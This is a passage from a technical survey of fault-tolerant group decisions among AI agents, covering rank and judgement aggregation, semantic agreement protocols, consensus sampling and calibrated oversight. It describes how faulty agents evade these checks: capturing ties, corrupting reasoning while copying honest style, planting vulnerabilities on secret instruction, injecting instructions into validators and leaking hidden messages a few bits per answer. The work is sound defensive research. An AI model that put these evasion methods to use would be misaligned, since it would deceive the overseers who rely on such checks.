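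For seven participants and two faults, the bound is 7/3, so the joint ranking's total distance from the honest rankings could be more than twice the smallest possible total. The guarantee is most useful when honest participants nearly agree, because the smallest total is then small, and so is 7/3 of it. If they agree completely, the smallest total is zero and the joint ranking must match theirs.

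To reach this bound, Melnyk and colleagues have each participant compute the median of the rankings it received and enter it into the algorithm described above. They claim that the result also satisfies Pareto validity, but the four-option cycle is a counterexample to this too. All four rotations are medians of that list, each with a total distance of 10, and each reverses an order that three of the four participants support.

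If everyone has the same list of rankings, the second stage is unnecessary, because they can all compute the same median and break ties by a fixed rule. The bound on distance then holds for any number of options. To show this, let R be the median of the whole list, M the median of the honest rankings, and d the number of pairs that R and M order differently. Let r and s be the total distances of R and M from the honest rankings. R's total distance from the t faulty rankings can be less than M's by at most td, so r ≤ s + td. Each of the n − t honest rankings differs from either R or M on each of the d pairs, so (n − t)d ≤ r + s. Combining these inequalities gives r ≤ s × n/(n − 2t).

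If n is also greater than mt, the median of a common list satisfies Pareto validity as well. Suppose the median put 2 above 1 although at most t participants do. Moving 1 up to just above 2, or moving 2 down to just below 1, would reduce the total distance by at least n − 2t on that pair, but may increase it on pairs that involve an option z in between. Only participants that put 2 above 1 can agree with both 2 above z and z above 1, so the increases from the two moves add up to at most 2t for each such option. There are at most m − 2 of these options, so at least one of the moves adds at most (m − 2)t. That is less than n − 2t when n > mt, so this move would reduce the total distance, and the original ranking can't have been the median.

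A company with a handful of options can find the median by trying every ranking, since five options have only 120 possible rankings. Checking the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten options is still feasible, but the problem becomes intractable for long lists.

Nobody gains by exaggerating when the group takes the median of numbers, another advantage that the Kemeny median mostly lacks. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that participants want the joint ranking to be as close as possible to their own. With at most three options and suitable tie-breaking, the Kemeny median then gives them no reason to lie. But with five or more options and an even number of participants, no rule can prevent participants from lying to their advantage if it treats them all alike and preserves every order on which they all agree. The same holds for four options when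 the number of participants is a multiple of four. A computer search produced the core of the proof, and a separate program verified the theorem.

Lederer also measured how much a participant can gain by lying, by counting the pairs of options on which the joint ranking matches the participant's true ranking. In the worst case with five options, a lie can multiply that number by 5 to 10 under the Kemeny median. Under the *Minimal Compromise rule*, which sorts options by the worst position that anyone gives them, the factor is only 3. However, this rule is a poor choice when some participants may be faulty, because a single participant can overrule everyone else's first choice. If six honest participants submit 1234 and one faulty participant submits 2341, option 1 has a worst position of 4, and the rule puts both 2 and 3 above it.

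### Linked yes-or-no judgements

Deciding on a ranking is a special case of *judgement aggregation*, in which participants answer several yes-or-no questions and logic rules out some combinations of answers. For rankings, the questions have the form "is 1 above 2?", and the combinations ruled out are cycles.

Suppose a company may deploy an agent only if its monitoring works (A) and its access controls hold (B). Three committees each judge whether A, B and "A and B" are true.

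| Committee | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every committee is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects their conjunction. If the company needs only a decision, the last column is enough, since two committees oppose deployment. But if it has to publish its reasons, or if later decisions will rely on the findings about A and B, it can't record all three majorities.

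The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing the majority vote with some other rule for each question doesn't solve the problem. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
- Its own judgements are always complete and consistent.
- It treats all participants alike (anonymity).
- Its answer to each question depends only on the participants' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question (systematicity).

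The three committees show why. The last two conditions mean that only the number of acceptances can matter, and that the same number must have the same effect for every proposition, including negations. If two acceptances are enough, the group accepts A, B and "not both", which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the group rejects all three. Rejecting "not both" means accepting "A and B", although the group has rejected each of them.

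Faults make the problem worse when the group wants to keep every answer that all honest participants share. In the table, A, B and "not both" each have two supporters, and in each case the committee that disagrees might be the faulty one. The group must therefore keep all three answers, even though they contradict one another. Adding a fourth committee removes this conflict. The counting argument for cycles applies because a contradiction, like a cycle, needs a certain number of answers that become consistent if any one is dropped. A conjunction of p premises can produce a contradiction among p + 1 answers, so the group needs n > (p + 1)t. A deployment checklist with six conditions and two possible faults would need at least 15 participants.

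### Ways to get a consistent set of answers

The simplest remedy is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. In the table, this approves deployment against the wishes of two committees. It can even overrule every honest participant. Suppose there are five committees. Two honest ones accept only A, two other honest ones accept only B, and a faulty one accepts both. Each premise passes by three to two, so the company deploys an agent that all four honest committees would have held back.

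Requiring more than (n + t)/2 acceptances for each premise prevents this. With five committees and one fault, each premise then needs four acceptances. Any two such quorums share an honest committee, so if both premises pass, at least one honest committee accepted both. However, a premise with a clear majority may count as unproven, which is acceptable only if the company can safely wait. The quorum also has to rise as premises are added. With four premises, all five committees would have to accept each one, and one faulty committee could then block every deployment.

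Voting on premises also gives honest committees a reason to misreport. Committee 2 in the table accepts A but opposes deployment. If it votes against A, A fails by two to one and the agent is not deployed. Lederer recounts a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that a rule can be immune to manipulation, broadly defined, only if it decides each question independently of the others. Voting on premises does not meet this condition, because it derives the conclusion from the premises.

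A second remedy is to choose the consistent set of answers with the smallest total distance to those submitted, counting one for each question answered differently. Nehring and Pivato call this the *median rule*, and for rankings it is the Kemeny median. With the five committees, accepting everything has a total distance of 8, rejecting everything has 7, and accepting only A or only B has 6. Both of the nearest sets reject deployment, so the company doesn't deploy. The faulty committee can still influence the stated reason by claiming to accept only A, which makes accepting only A the single nearest set. For two premises and their conjunction, the median rule keeps every answer that all honest participants share whenever n > 3t, as a comparison of the four consistent sets shows.

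The median rule gives up the majority's answer on some question, and which one can depend on how the list of questions was drafted. In the table of three committees, the set that accepts everything is tied with the two that accept a single premise, at a distance of 4 each. If the questionnaire asks about the conjunction twice in different words, the distance rises to 6 for accepting everything but only to 5 for the other two, which breaks the tie against deployment. An opponent of deployment able to add that question wouldn't need to corrupt any committee. Nehring and Pivato's case for treating all questions equally depends on the assumption that no question matters more than the rest, which is doubtful when one of them decides whether the agent runs.

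The group can instead adopt one participant's whole set of answers. This guarantees consistency without any search, provided that software sends back any submission that contradicts itself. But the chosen participant may be faulty. If one of five participants is faulty and the group picks at random, it will adopt the faulty participant's answers a fifth of the time.

If the group adopts the submission closest to all the others, a faulty participant can win by submitting something that resembles a compromise. Suppose five participants, one of them faulty, answer nine independent questions. All four honest participants say yes to the first. Each says no to two of the remaining eight, and no two of them say no to the same question. The faulty participant says no to the first question and yes to the rest. Any two honest submissions differ on four questions, but each differs from the faulty one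 on only three. The faulty submission therefore has a total distance of 12 and each honest one has 15, so the group adopts the faulty submission and gets the wrong answer to the only question on which all the honest participants agreed. The median rule would have answered yes to all nine questions, a combination that nobody submitted.

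## Deciding on written proposals

AI systems and committees often submit text, such as a recommendation with its reasons. Suppose one participant writes "Stop the agent after six hours, because our alerts miss slow faults", and another writes "Gradual failures go unnoticed here, so nobody should leave it running past 6 h". They recommend the same limit for the same reason but have no words in common. By contrast, "The tests found no faults before the sixth hour" and "The tests found no faults after the sixth hour" differ by only one word but mean very different things.

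Wording has no order that would let the group drop the extremes, and honest texts match too rarely for it to count identical ones.

### Turning texts into vectors

The obvious remedy is an *embedding*, in which a model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the encoder so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The angle between two vectors measures how far apart the texts are in meaning. Since every proposal is a point, the group could in principle choose a decision from the safe area.

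Exact convex validity is impractical for written proposals. A typical encoder produces 768 coordinates, so by the bound that Vaidya and Garg proved, a group needs at least 770 participants to tolerate a single fault. A group of ten would almost never find a safe point, even with t = 1. Ten different texts in 768 dimensions almost always form the corners of a higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and its safe area is empty for the same reason as the triangle's.

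Even with a safe point, someone would still have to write a text that matches it, and that author might be faulty.

A group can avoid the bound if it accepts a weaker goal than computing a point in the honest range. It can check whether enough proposals lie close together and, if they do, treat them as having the same meaning. Whether this works depends on how closely the honest proposals cluster and how far the faulty ones are from them.

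### A protocol with three outcomes

Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol of this kind and tested it on 50 climate claims. Ten GPT-4o mini participants, two of them faulty, judged each claim from the same evidence. Each submitted a verdict ("supported", "refuted" or "insufficient evidence"), the evidence it relied on and a written rationale.

1. The participants exchange proposals by a broadcast that gives all honest participants the same list.
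2. Each participant groups the proposals by verdict and selects the largest group. If two groups tie, "supported" takes precedence over "refuted", and "refuted" over "insufficient evidence". If the largest group has fewer than 2t + 1 = 5 members, the participants abstain.
3. Within that group, they look for a core of at least five texts that all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of one text in the core. If there is one, they *commit to the meaning*: they compute a central vector for the core, round it, and sign a short digital fingerprint of the result together with the verdict.
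4. If there is no such core but the verdict leads the next one by at least one vote, they *commit to the verdict* and sign only that. Otherwise they abstain.

Either commitment needs five signatures. When the faulty participants wrote without seeing the honest proposals, the group reached a decision on 45 of the 50 claims and committed to the meaning on 37. When the faulty participants read the honest proposals first, the figures were 46 and 36. The two tests also used different mixes of attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reading first.

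### How two faulty votes captured a tie

On one claim, five honest participants answered "insufficient evidence" and three answered "supported". Both faulty participants also answered "supported", which made the vote five to five, and the published tie-break rule selected "supported". The "supported" group had the minimum five members, and their texts were close enough to form a core. The protocol therefore issued a fully signed commitment to the meaning of the honest minority's answer.

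This attack needs fewer faulty participants than outvoting the honest majority, which would have taken three. The protocol was vulnerable because it didn't check the lead in step 3, only in step 4, which the participants never reached.

The requirement of five members was also weak for a group of ten. The usual overlap condition, a quorum greater than (n + t)/2, would require seven. Xu and Ounis didn't need overlapping quorums to prevent conflicting decisions, because every honest participant applies the same rule to the same list. But a quorum of seven would have made a tie impossible.

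Their fix takes four lines of code and requires a lead of at least one vote in step 3 as well. When the faulty participants wrote without seeing the honest proposals, the fix reduced the number of decisions from 45 to 44 by removing the wrong one. When they read the honest proposals first, the number stayed at 46. After the fix, no decision in either test contradicted the most common honest verdict, although with only 50 claims the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

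A verdict can still win by one vote without leading among the honest participants. Suppose four honest participants answer "insufficient evidence", three "supported" and one "refuted". If both faulty participants vote for "supported", it wins five to four. Two faulty votes can add at most two to a verdict's lead, so the group needs a lead of three to be certain that the winner also leads among the honest participants. Requiring that lead reduces the number of decisions to 36 when the faulty participants write without seeing the honest proposals, and to 32 when they read them first.

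### What the containment lemma rules out

Xu and Ounis prove that comparing the texts doesn't let the group accept a smaller lead if the verdict has to be guaranteed. For the texts alone to guarantee it, the core must have more than (n + t)/2 members. With ten participants, two of them dishonest, that means at least seven. At least five of those seven are honest, which is a majority of the eight honest participants.

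But all seven also have the same verdict, so any other verdict has at most three supporters. The shared verdict therefore leads by at least four votes, more than the three needed to guarantee it by vote count. This is the *containment lemma*: whenever the core is large enough to guarantee the verdict, the vote count already guarantees it.

The full protocol with both guarantees therefore decides the same cases as a signed majority vote that requires a lead of more than t. In the tests, both decided the same 36 claims in one setting and the same 32 in the other. The core reached seven members on only 17 of the 36 and 14 of the 32. The lemma follows from counting, so a larger experiment could not reveal a difference.

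In these tests, close texts were not a useful sign of a correct verdict, although the lemma allows that they could be one without guaranteeing it. The tightness of the core predicted a correct verdict worse than chance, while the size of the lead predicted it moderately well.

This leaves the reasons as the one thing that comparing texts might protect and counting verdicts cannot.

### Honest texts are too far apart

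The original attacks could not test this because the faulty participants aimed to vote against the most common honest verdict, which usually put them outside the group whose texts the protocol compared. Xu and Ounis therefore wrote new attacks that give the honest verdict and cite real evidence but corrupt the reasoning. One kind changes the scope, such as by widening a time span or turning "some" into "most". The other substitutes an argument that the evidence doesn't support. In half of the attacks, the faulty participant also imitates the honest participants' style.

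In a pilot with ten claims and 40 attacks, 70% to 100% of the attacks of each type entered the core. The protocol decided all ten claims, and every decision rested on at least one corrupted text. This happened partly because the code, contrary to the design, accepted chains of texts in which each is close to the next but the first and last may be far apart. Correcting the code would exclude some of the substituted arguments but hardly any of the changes in scope.

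The main reason is that honest texts differ widely from one another. Across 80 honest proposals, the median distance from the centre of the other honest texts was 0.528 radians, and a tenth were more than 0.992 radians away, well outside the protocol's radius of 0.65. The median distances for the different types of attack ranged from 0.58 to 0.85, so a radius wide enough to keep 90% of honest texts would also admit at least half of the attacks of each type. With all 50 claims, the radius needed to keep 90% of honest texts falls only to 0.94.

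A smaller radius doesn't help in this protocol. When Xu and Ounis reduced it from 0.85 to 0.45, the share of attacks counted as support for a signed decision rose from 85% to 100%. The core test failed more often, so the participants more often moved on to step 4, which accepts everyone with the winning verdict and ignores their texts. At 0.45, the group never committed to the meaning of the texts.

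### Comparing words instead of vectors

A much simpler test recognised the attacks better than the encoder did. It lists the words that appear in more than half of the other proposals and measures the overlap between that list and the words in the proposal being tested. If the list has 20 words and the proposal has 30 different words, 15 of them on the list, there are 35 different words in total and the overlap is 15/35, or 0.43. A lower overlap makes the proposal more suspicious.

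Xu and Ounis compared this test with the encoder and three others. The middle column below gives the probability that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random honest text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of attacks caught when the threshold wrongly rejects 5% of honest texts. The ranges cover the types of attack. The first three tests used 50 claims, 200 attacks and 400 honest texts, and the last two used ten claims, 40 attacks and at most 80 honest texts.

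| Test | Probability of ranking correctly | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between vectors | 0.62–0.74 | 0–8% |
| Shared words | 0.87–0.98 | 38–80% |
| Shared evidence citations | 0.55–0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.78–0.88 | 10–50% |
| Model trained to detect contradictions | 0.65 | 5–25% |

The encoder did poorly even though its scores measured distance from the centre of the honest texts, which real participants couldn't know. Encoders are trained to ignore differences in wording and respond to topic and opinion, so they do poorly on these attacks, which keep the topic and opinion but change a few decisive words. Checking citations also fails, because the attacks cite the same real evidence.

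The paper concludes that no filter can work on free text because honest texts are so scattered. Its results don't support so broad a claim, since the word test caught up to 80% of attacks on free text. They do show that distance between vectors is a poor filter.

Comparing words has another advantage when participants must sign a fingerprint of the result. Fingerprints match only if the inputs are identical, and counting words gives the same whole numbers on every system. The same encoder, however, can give slightly different numbers on different systems. If one participant computes 0.12345649 and another 0.12345651, rounding to six decimal places gives 0.123456 and 0.123457, so they sign different fingerprints. Coarser rounding makes such mismatches rarer but can't rule them out.

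An attacker who knows about the word test can still defeat it. "The limit was long because monitoring missed the fault" and "Monitoring missed the fault because the limit was long" contain the same words but reverse cause and effect. Xu and Ounis acknowledge this weakness but did not test such an attack. The test also penalises an honest participant who notices something the others missed, and it can't detect an error that most participants share.

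### Tighter output formats

The company can also reduce the spread of honest texts by restricting what participants may write. Xu and Ounis tried three formats: a rationale of up to 120 words, a form with fixed fields such as direction and scope, and an answer of at most six words. They tested the formats on eight claims, with 64 honest texts and 16 attacks for each.

With short answers, the median distance of honest texts from their centre fell from 0.430 radians to 0.020, while the typical attack stayed at about 0.69. The typical attack was then well outside the distance that covers 90% of honest answers, whereas with free text it was just inside. The form reduced the median honest distance only to 0.329, perhaps because participants could still word their entries differently.

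The best detector, the word test, did not improve with greater separation. It caught 81% of attacks on free text, 75% on forms and 50% on short answers. These attacks were cruder than the earlier ones and the samples were small, so the exact figures mean little. A group whose honest answers are nearly identical no longer needs an encoder, because it can count matching answers and abstain if none has enough support.

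### What the group should agree on

A company can turn the text into fields that existing rules can handle, adopt one participant's text whole, or agree only on the verdict.

A written proposal can be split into fields that each have a defined range. The recommendation to stop the agent after six hours, for example, could become an action from a fixed list, a number of hours and a risk label. The group then decides the action by counting votes, the number by trimming extreme values and the label by using a tree of possible labels. Fields that constrain one another, such as the shares of a fixed budget, must be decided together.

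This method protects only what the form asks for. If the form has no field for conditions, the decision will omit "but only while an engineer is on call" even if every honest participant would have added it. Whoever designs the form therefore has considerable influence over the outcome. If a model fills in the fields from free text, it can misread an honest proposal, and the method would then protect the wrong value.

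A group can adopt one proposal whole, which keeps its conditions and reasoning together and means the group only has to vote for or against it. He and Yu (2026) use this approach in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* for AI agents that change a company's computing systems. The agent submits a contract listing the resources it wants to change, the operations it will perform and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, along with a record of the evidence it used. A panel of AI validators with different models and roles votes on the whole contract. Each signed vote includes fingerprints of the contract and the evidence, so nobody can later attach the vote to a different version.

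Well-formed proposals still need this vote. In one example, an agent has to free up disk space and finds a folder called "active" among the backups. It takes the name to mean backups in progress and deletes the contents, which are the only restore points for the live database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so it passes checks of syntax and access rights.

In scenarios that He and Yu devised themselves, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, while a single validator approved 18.5%. The median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The error rates exclude ambiguous scenarios, where validators would be most likely to disagree or share a mistake.

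A faulty author can still hide a flaw that the validators miss, or include instructions in the text that take control of the validators as they read it. Approval means that enough honest participants accepted the text, not that they prefer it to the alternatives. If the group considers one leader's proposal at a time, as in the earlier systems Jo describes, the leader decides which text the others judge.

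Self-reported confidence may be false, so choosing the author by it makes this worse. In Xu and Ounis's tests, votes weighted by confidence contradicted the most common honest verdict on 12% of claims, while a plain majority vote never did. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes that each recipient assess the confidence of the answers for itself.

If the company only needs to know whether to deploy an agent, a vote with an adequate quorum or lead is enough, and the containment lemma shows that comparing the rationales would not strengthen the vote's guarantee. But this vote gives the reasons no protection. In the pilot, all 40 texts with corrupted reasoning were among those supporting the signed verdict. Two groups could also reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons and leave identical records.

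Someone may later rely on an explanation that the group never agreed to. Suppose the group approves an agent for deployment, and the company publishes one participant's statement that "the tests covered all customer data", when they covered only some of it. Every honest participant may have voted for deployment without accepting that claim. The company should publish such statements as individual opinions, and hold a separate vote on any reason it wants to present as the group's own.

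If the company keeps the signed texts, an auditor can check what each participant wrote, but privacy rules may require the company to delete them. Xu and Ounis tested whether the central vector, stored with the decision, could replace the texts. They compared it with 350 later accounts of groups' conclusions, 150 of them faithful and 200 with altered reasons or scope. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of the faithful accounts, the comparison detected 21% of the altered ones. It detected substituted arguments better than changes in scope, so an auditor could easily miss a change from "some" customer data to "all".

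## Sampling from several models and abstaining when they do not overlap

For a given prompt, a language model gives every possible answer a probability, and a group can combine these probabilities across models instead of comparing finished texts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes this for harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. For example, a picture of a horse can carry a hidden message (*steganography*) and still look ordinary, but the model that hid the message gives that exact picture a far higher probability than other models do.

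A model is safe here if it is very unlikely to produce an unsafe output. This is a stronger requirement than honesty, since an honest participant can be mistaken. The designer assumes that at least s of the n models are safe, so s = n − t if up to t may be faulty. Nobody has to know which models are safe or define which outputs are unsafe.

### The pointwise median

Suppose A and B are safe, C is faulty, and a prompt has three possible outputs. Outputs a and b are harmless, and u is unsafe.

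| Output | A | B | C | Mean of all three | Median | Mean of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.297 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| u | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the company picks a model at random and uses its output, it gets u 34% of the time. The *pointwise median* instead takes the median probability for each output. The three medians add up to 0.91, and dividing each by this total gives u a probability of only 1.1%.

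The guarantee depends on the *overlap* of the safe models, which is the sum over all outputs of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each one. Here it is 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.91. If most models are safe, the median probability for each output lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. The medians therefore add up to at least the overlap, and the median for an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities for it. The risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap, or 0.02/0.91 ≈ 2.2%.

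However, nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution when there are astronomically many possible texts.

### The algorithm

*Consensus sampling* avoids this problem by testing one candidate at a time:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Ask every model for the probability it gives that output, and sort the n answers.
3. Divide the mean of the s lowest probabilities by the mean of all n. Return the output with this probability.
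4. Otherwise, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

With s = 2, the algorithm accepts 69% of draws of a, 67% of draws of b and only 3% of draws of u, because two of the three models assign u a low probability.

The bound on the risk has a short proof. In one round, the chance of returning a particular output is the chance of drawing it (the mean of all n probabilities) times the chance of accepting it. The product is the mean of the s lowest probabilities for that output, which can't exceed the mean over any fixed set of s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, one round returns something unsafe with at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so

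risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The probability Z that a round returns anything is the sum of the last column, 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.46. The algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which has probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. With R = 5, it abstains about 4.6% of the time and returns u about 2.1% of the time, which is below the bound of 5%. More rounds would make abstention rarer, and the probability of returning u would stay below 0.01/Z ≈ 2.2% however large R is.

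The median has a lower risk in this example, but the guarantee must hold whichever outputs are unsafe. If output a is the unsafe one, the two safest models are B and C, with an average risk of 25%. The median distribution's risk is 2.20 times that average, and the risk of consensus sampling without a limit on rounds is 2.17 times that average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule with the same abstention rate has a lower worst-case ratio than consensus sampling.

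If most models are safe, the safe models can also limit how often the algorithm abstains. Z is then at least the overlap of the best-matching t + 1 safe models, divided by s. In the example, this lower bound is 0.91/2 = 0.455, so the algorithm abstains at most 4.8% of the time, whatever probabilities C reports.

Both guarantees need only n > 2t, because the models don't have to reach agreement with one another. A trusted operator runs the algorithm and must make sure that each model's outputs follow the probabilities it reports. Suppose all three models report a 1% probability for u, but C actually produces it every time. The algorithm would then accept u whenever it came up, which would be in 34% of draws. The operator can prevent this by getting each model's probabilities for the next word fragment and making the random choice itself.

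### Experiments and limits

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 bits. One safe source produced random strings, another safe source slightly favoured 1s over 0s, and an unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. The algorithm suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, because a random string contains a given one-bit message half the time.

A second test used the image model Janus-Pro-7B with 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same model,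 so they overlapped completely. The test therefore checks the mechanism but doesn't show whether different models overlap enough.

Different language models often do not overlap. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in copyright protection that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. Small differences in style can be enough to remove most of the overlap. Suppose one model chooses "but" over "however" 60% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice, but only about 4% over 100 independent choices. Real models may overlap more, because a model that continues a text tends to keep to the conventions already in it.

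*Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a related rule to real language models one token (word fragment) at a time. The rule keeps only tokens that both reference models offer, and the system abstains if there are none. In one test, it abstained inside or just after an animal's name.

Overlap is more likely for short, constrained answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer with hints from larger models. They also consider multiplying the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but raises the risk bound by the same factor, so the change makes sense only if safe models almost never produce the harm in question.

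The basic method already depends on such low risks. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gave the example of models that an attacker can get past about 5% of the time, for which a bound ten times higher is of little use. The method works better against hidden messages and backdoors. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s models, whereas some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models at once. Like voting, the method does not protect against a fault that the models share.

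The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. At 2.1% per answer, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 50 is about 65%. Faulty models can also leak information gradually. For each answer, they can in effect choose which of R safe samples the algorithm returns, or whether it returns one at all, which conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 5 that is about 2.6 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking the 67-bit card number over 26 answers.

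Finally, the operator needs the models' probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that abstention is unacceptable in ordinary work such as programming or medical diagnosis, and proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which always returns an answer. The algorithm runs the same first R rounds but keeps the failed candidates. If every round fails, it selects up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. It scores each candidate by adding up the n − s highest probabilities the models gave that candidate, then returns the one with the highest score.

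A faulty model can easily inflate those highest probabilities. In the example, suppose the five failed candidates are a and four copies of u. The algorithm selects a and u. The highest probability for a is 0.59, from A, and the highest for u is 1, from C, so the algorithm returns u.

The bound on the risk now has a second term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. The paper calls this term negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But it also keeps R no larger than n, and Z may be tiny. With seven models, seven rounds and Z = 0.01, the algorithm reaches the final step 93% of the time, and the proof puts no useful limit on ρ. The guarantee therefore still assumes substantial overlap, the condition under which the original algorithm rarely abstains anyway.

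The paper's simulations used probabilities based on small Qwen models. With fewer than half the models faulty, the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model was 20% for the original algorithm and 83% for the new version. But the original abstained in 72% of runs, and this measure counts an abstention the same as an answer from a faulty model. From the same figures, the original returned a faulty model's answer in about 8% of runs and the new version in about 17%. When the faulty models colluded, these shares were 16% and 32%. An answer from a faulty model isn't necessarily unsafe, but the new version gains its extra answers by accepting more from faulty models.

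### Falling back on a cautious action

A group can also choose a cautious action when its members disagree. In *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, a method by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a main agent proposes several actions and a group of overseers scores each one. The options always include a baseline a₀, such as handing the task to a person. The system picks the action a with the highest value of

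U(a) − λ × Δ(a), where Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(a₀)|.

U(a) is the agent's own score for action a, and qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score. The penalty Δ(a) measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the baseline, and λ is its weight. After each decision, the operator observes the resulting loss ℓ, from 0 to 1, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the loss rate the company will tolerate and η is the step size.

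Suppose the agent gives an eight-hour run a score of 0.9 and staying switched off 0.3, and the run's penalty is 0.5. With λ = 1, the run scores 0.4 after the penalty, so the agent chooses it over staying off. If the run causes harm, with α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, λ rises to 1.285. The same run then scores about 0.26, so the agent stays off. Each harmless decision lowers λ by 0.015, and after six of them the agent may run again.

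One harmful decision raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, which holds the long-run rate of harm to one in 20. After T decisions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level above which the baseline always wins. With λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 1.2, the bound is 10% after 100 decisions and 5.5% after 1,000. It holds even if an attacker chooses the cases. However, the baseline must never cause any loss, the overseers must rate every other action at least slightly differently from it, and the operator must find out about each loss. Because λ rises only after harm has occurred, Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for rare catastrophes.

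A test of the system used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten overseers running on a weaker model scored each patch after seeing a few files from the project. The least thorough patch, which never contained a planted vulnerability, was the baseline. With a 5% target, the system accepted a vulnerable patch in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% without oversight.

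But it solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for the baseline alone and 29.0% without oversight. It solved seven more problems than the baseline while accepting 15 vulnerable patches. In a simpler version of the test, the system deferred in 66% of cases when the target was 5%.

The method's main advantage over voting was that it adapted quickly. When the share of cases with a corrupted patch jumped from 20% to 80%, the method accepted a vulnerable patch in 6.1% of cases, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

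### Passing uncertain answers to a person

A simple rule is to act on an answer only when all the models agree, and otherwise ask a person. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models agreed on 85% of the problems in a mathematics test, and that 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, only 77% of unanimous answers were right, because the models made the same errors.

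*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, *Conformal Social Choice*, that gives the person a shortlist instead. Three models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and each states a probability for every option. The system averages each option's three probabilities and compares the averages with a threshold.

The system sets the threshold using questions with known answers. For each one, it records 1 minus the averaged probability of the right answer. With 99 such questions and a 5% error rate, it takes the 95th smallest of these numbers. If that number is 0.8, it keeps every option with an averaged probability of at least 0.2. With averages of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, one option remains and the system acts on it. With 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, two remain and a person chooses between them. If no option remains, a person reviews the whole question.

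The shortlist then includes the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, provided that new questions resemble the known ones. This holds for a debate round chosen in advance, but not if the system stops at the first round that leaves a single option. It also does not mean that when only one option remains, that option is right 95% of the time.

Across eight fields, the models ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 586 of 4,158 questions. The system kept more than one option, and so referred the question to a person, on 81.9% of these and on 31.9% of the questions with a unanimous right answer. In law, it settled on a single option for 6.2% of questions and left the rest to people. Acting only when the top average was at least 0.95 worked nearly as well. This rule referred 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the unanimous right ones to a person. It provides no guarantee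 or shortlist, but it is much simpler.

How the models reached agreement may be more informative than the agreement itself. On the medical questions in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), models that saw evidence against their consensus abandoned it 14% to 27% of the time when it was wrong, but only 3% to 6% of the time when it was right.

### How these guarantees differ from convex validity

| Procedure | When participants disagree | Guarantee |
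|---|---|---|
| Safe area | Returns a compromise | Every decision lies in the honest range |
| Consensus sampling | Abstains | Limits the risk of each answer to R times the average for the s safest models |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Returns a failed candidate | Adds a term that is small only with enough overlap |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight | Takes the baseline action | Limits the average loss over many decisions |
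| Conformal Social Choice | Asks a person | Keeps the right answer on the shortlist at a chosen average rate |

A bound on the probability of harm doesn't guarantee that the decision falls within the honest range. In the example, A and B both give u a probability of 1%, so every weighted average of their distributions does too. When consensus sampling returns an answer, that answer is u about 2.2% of the time, which is outside the range.

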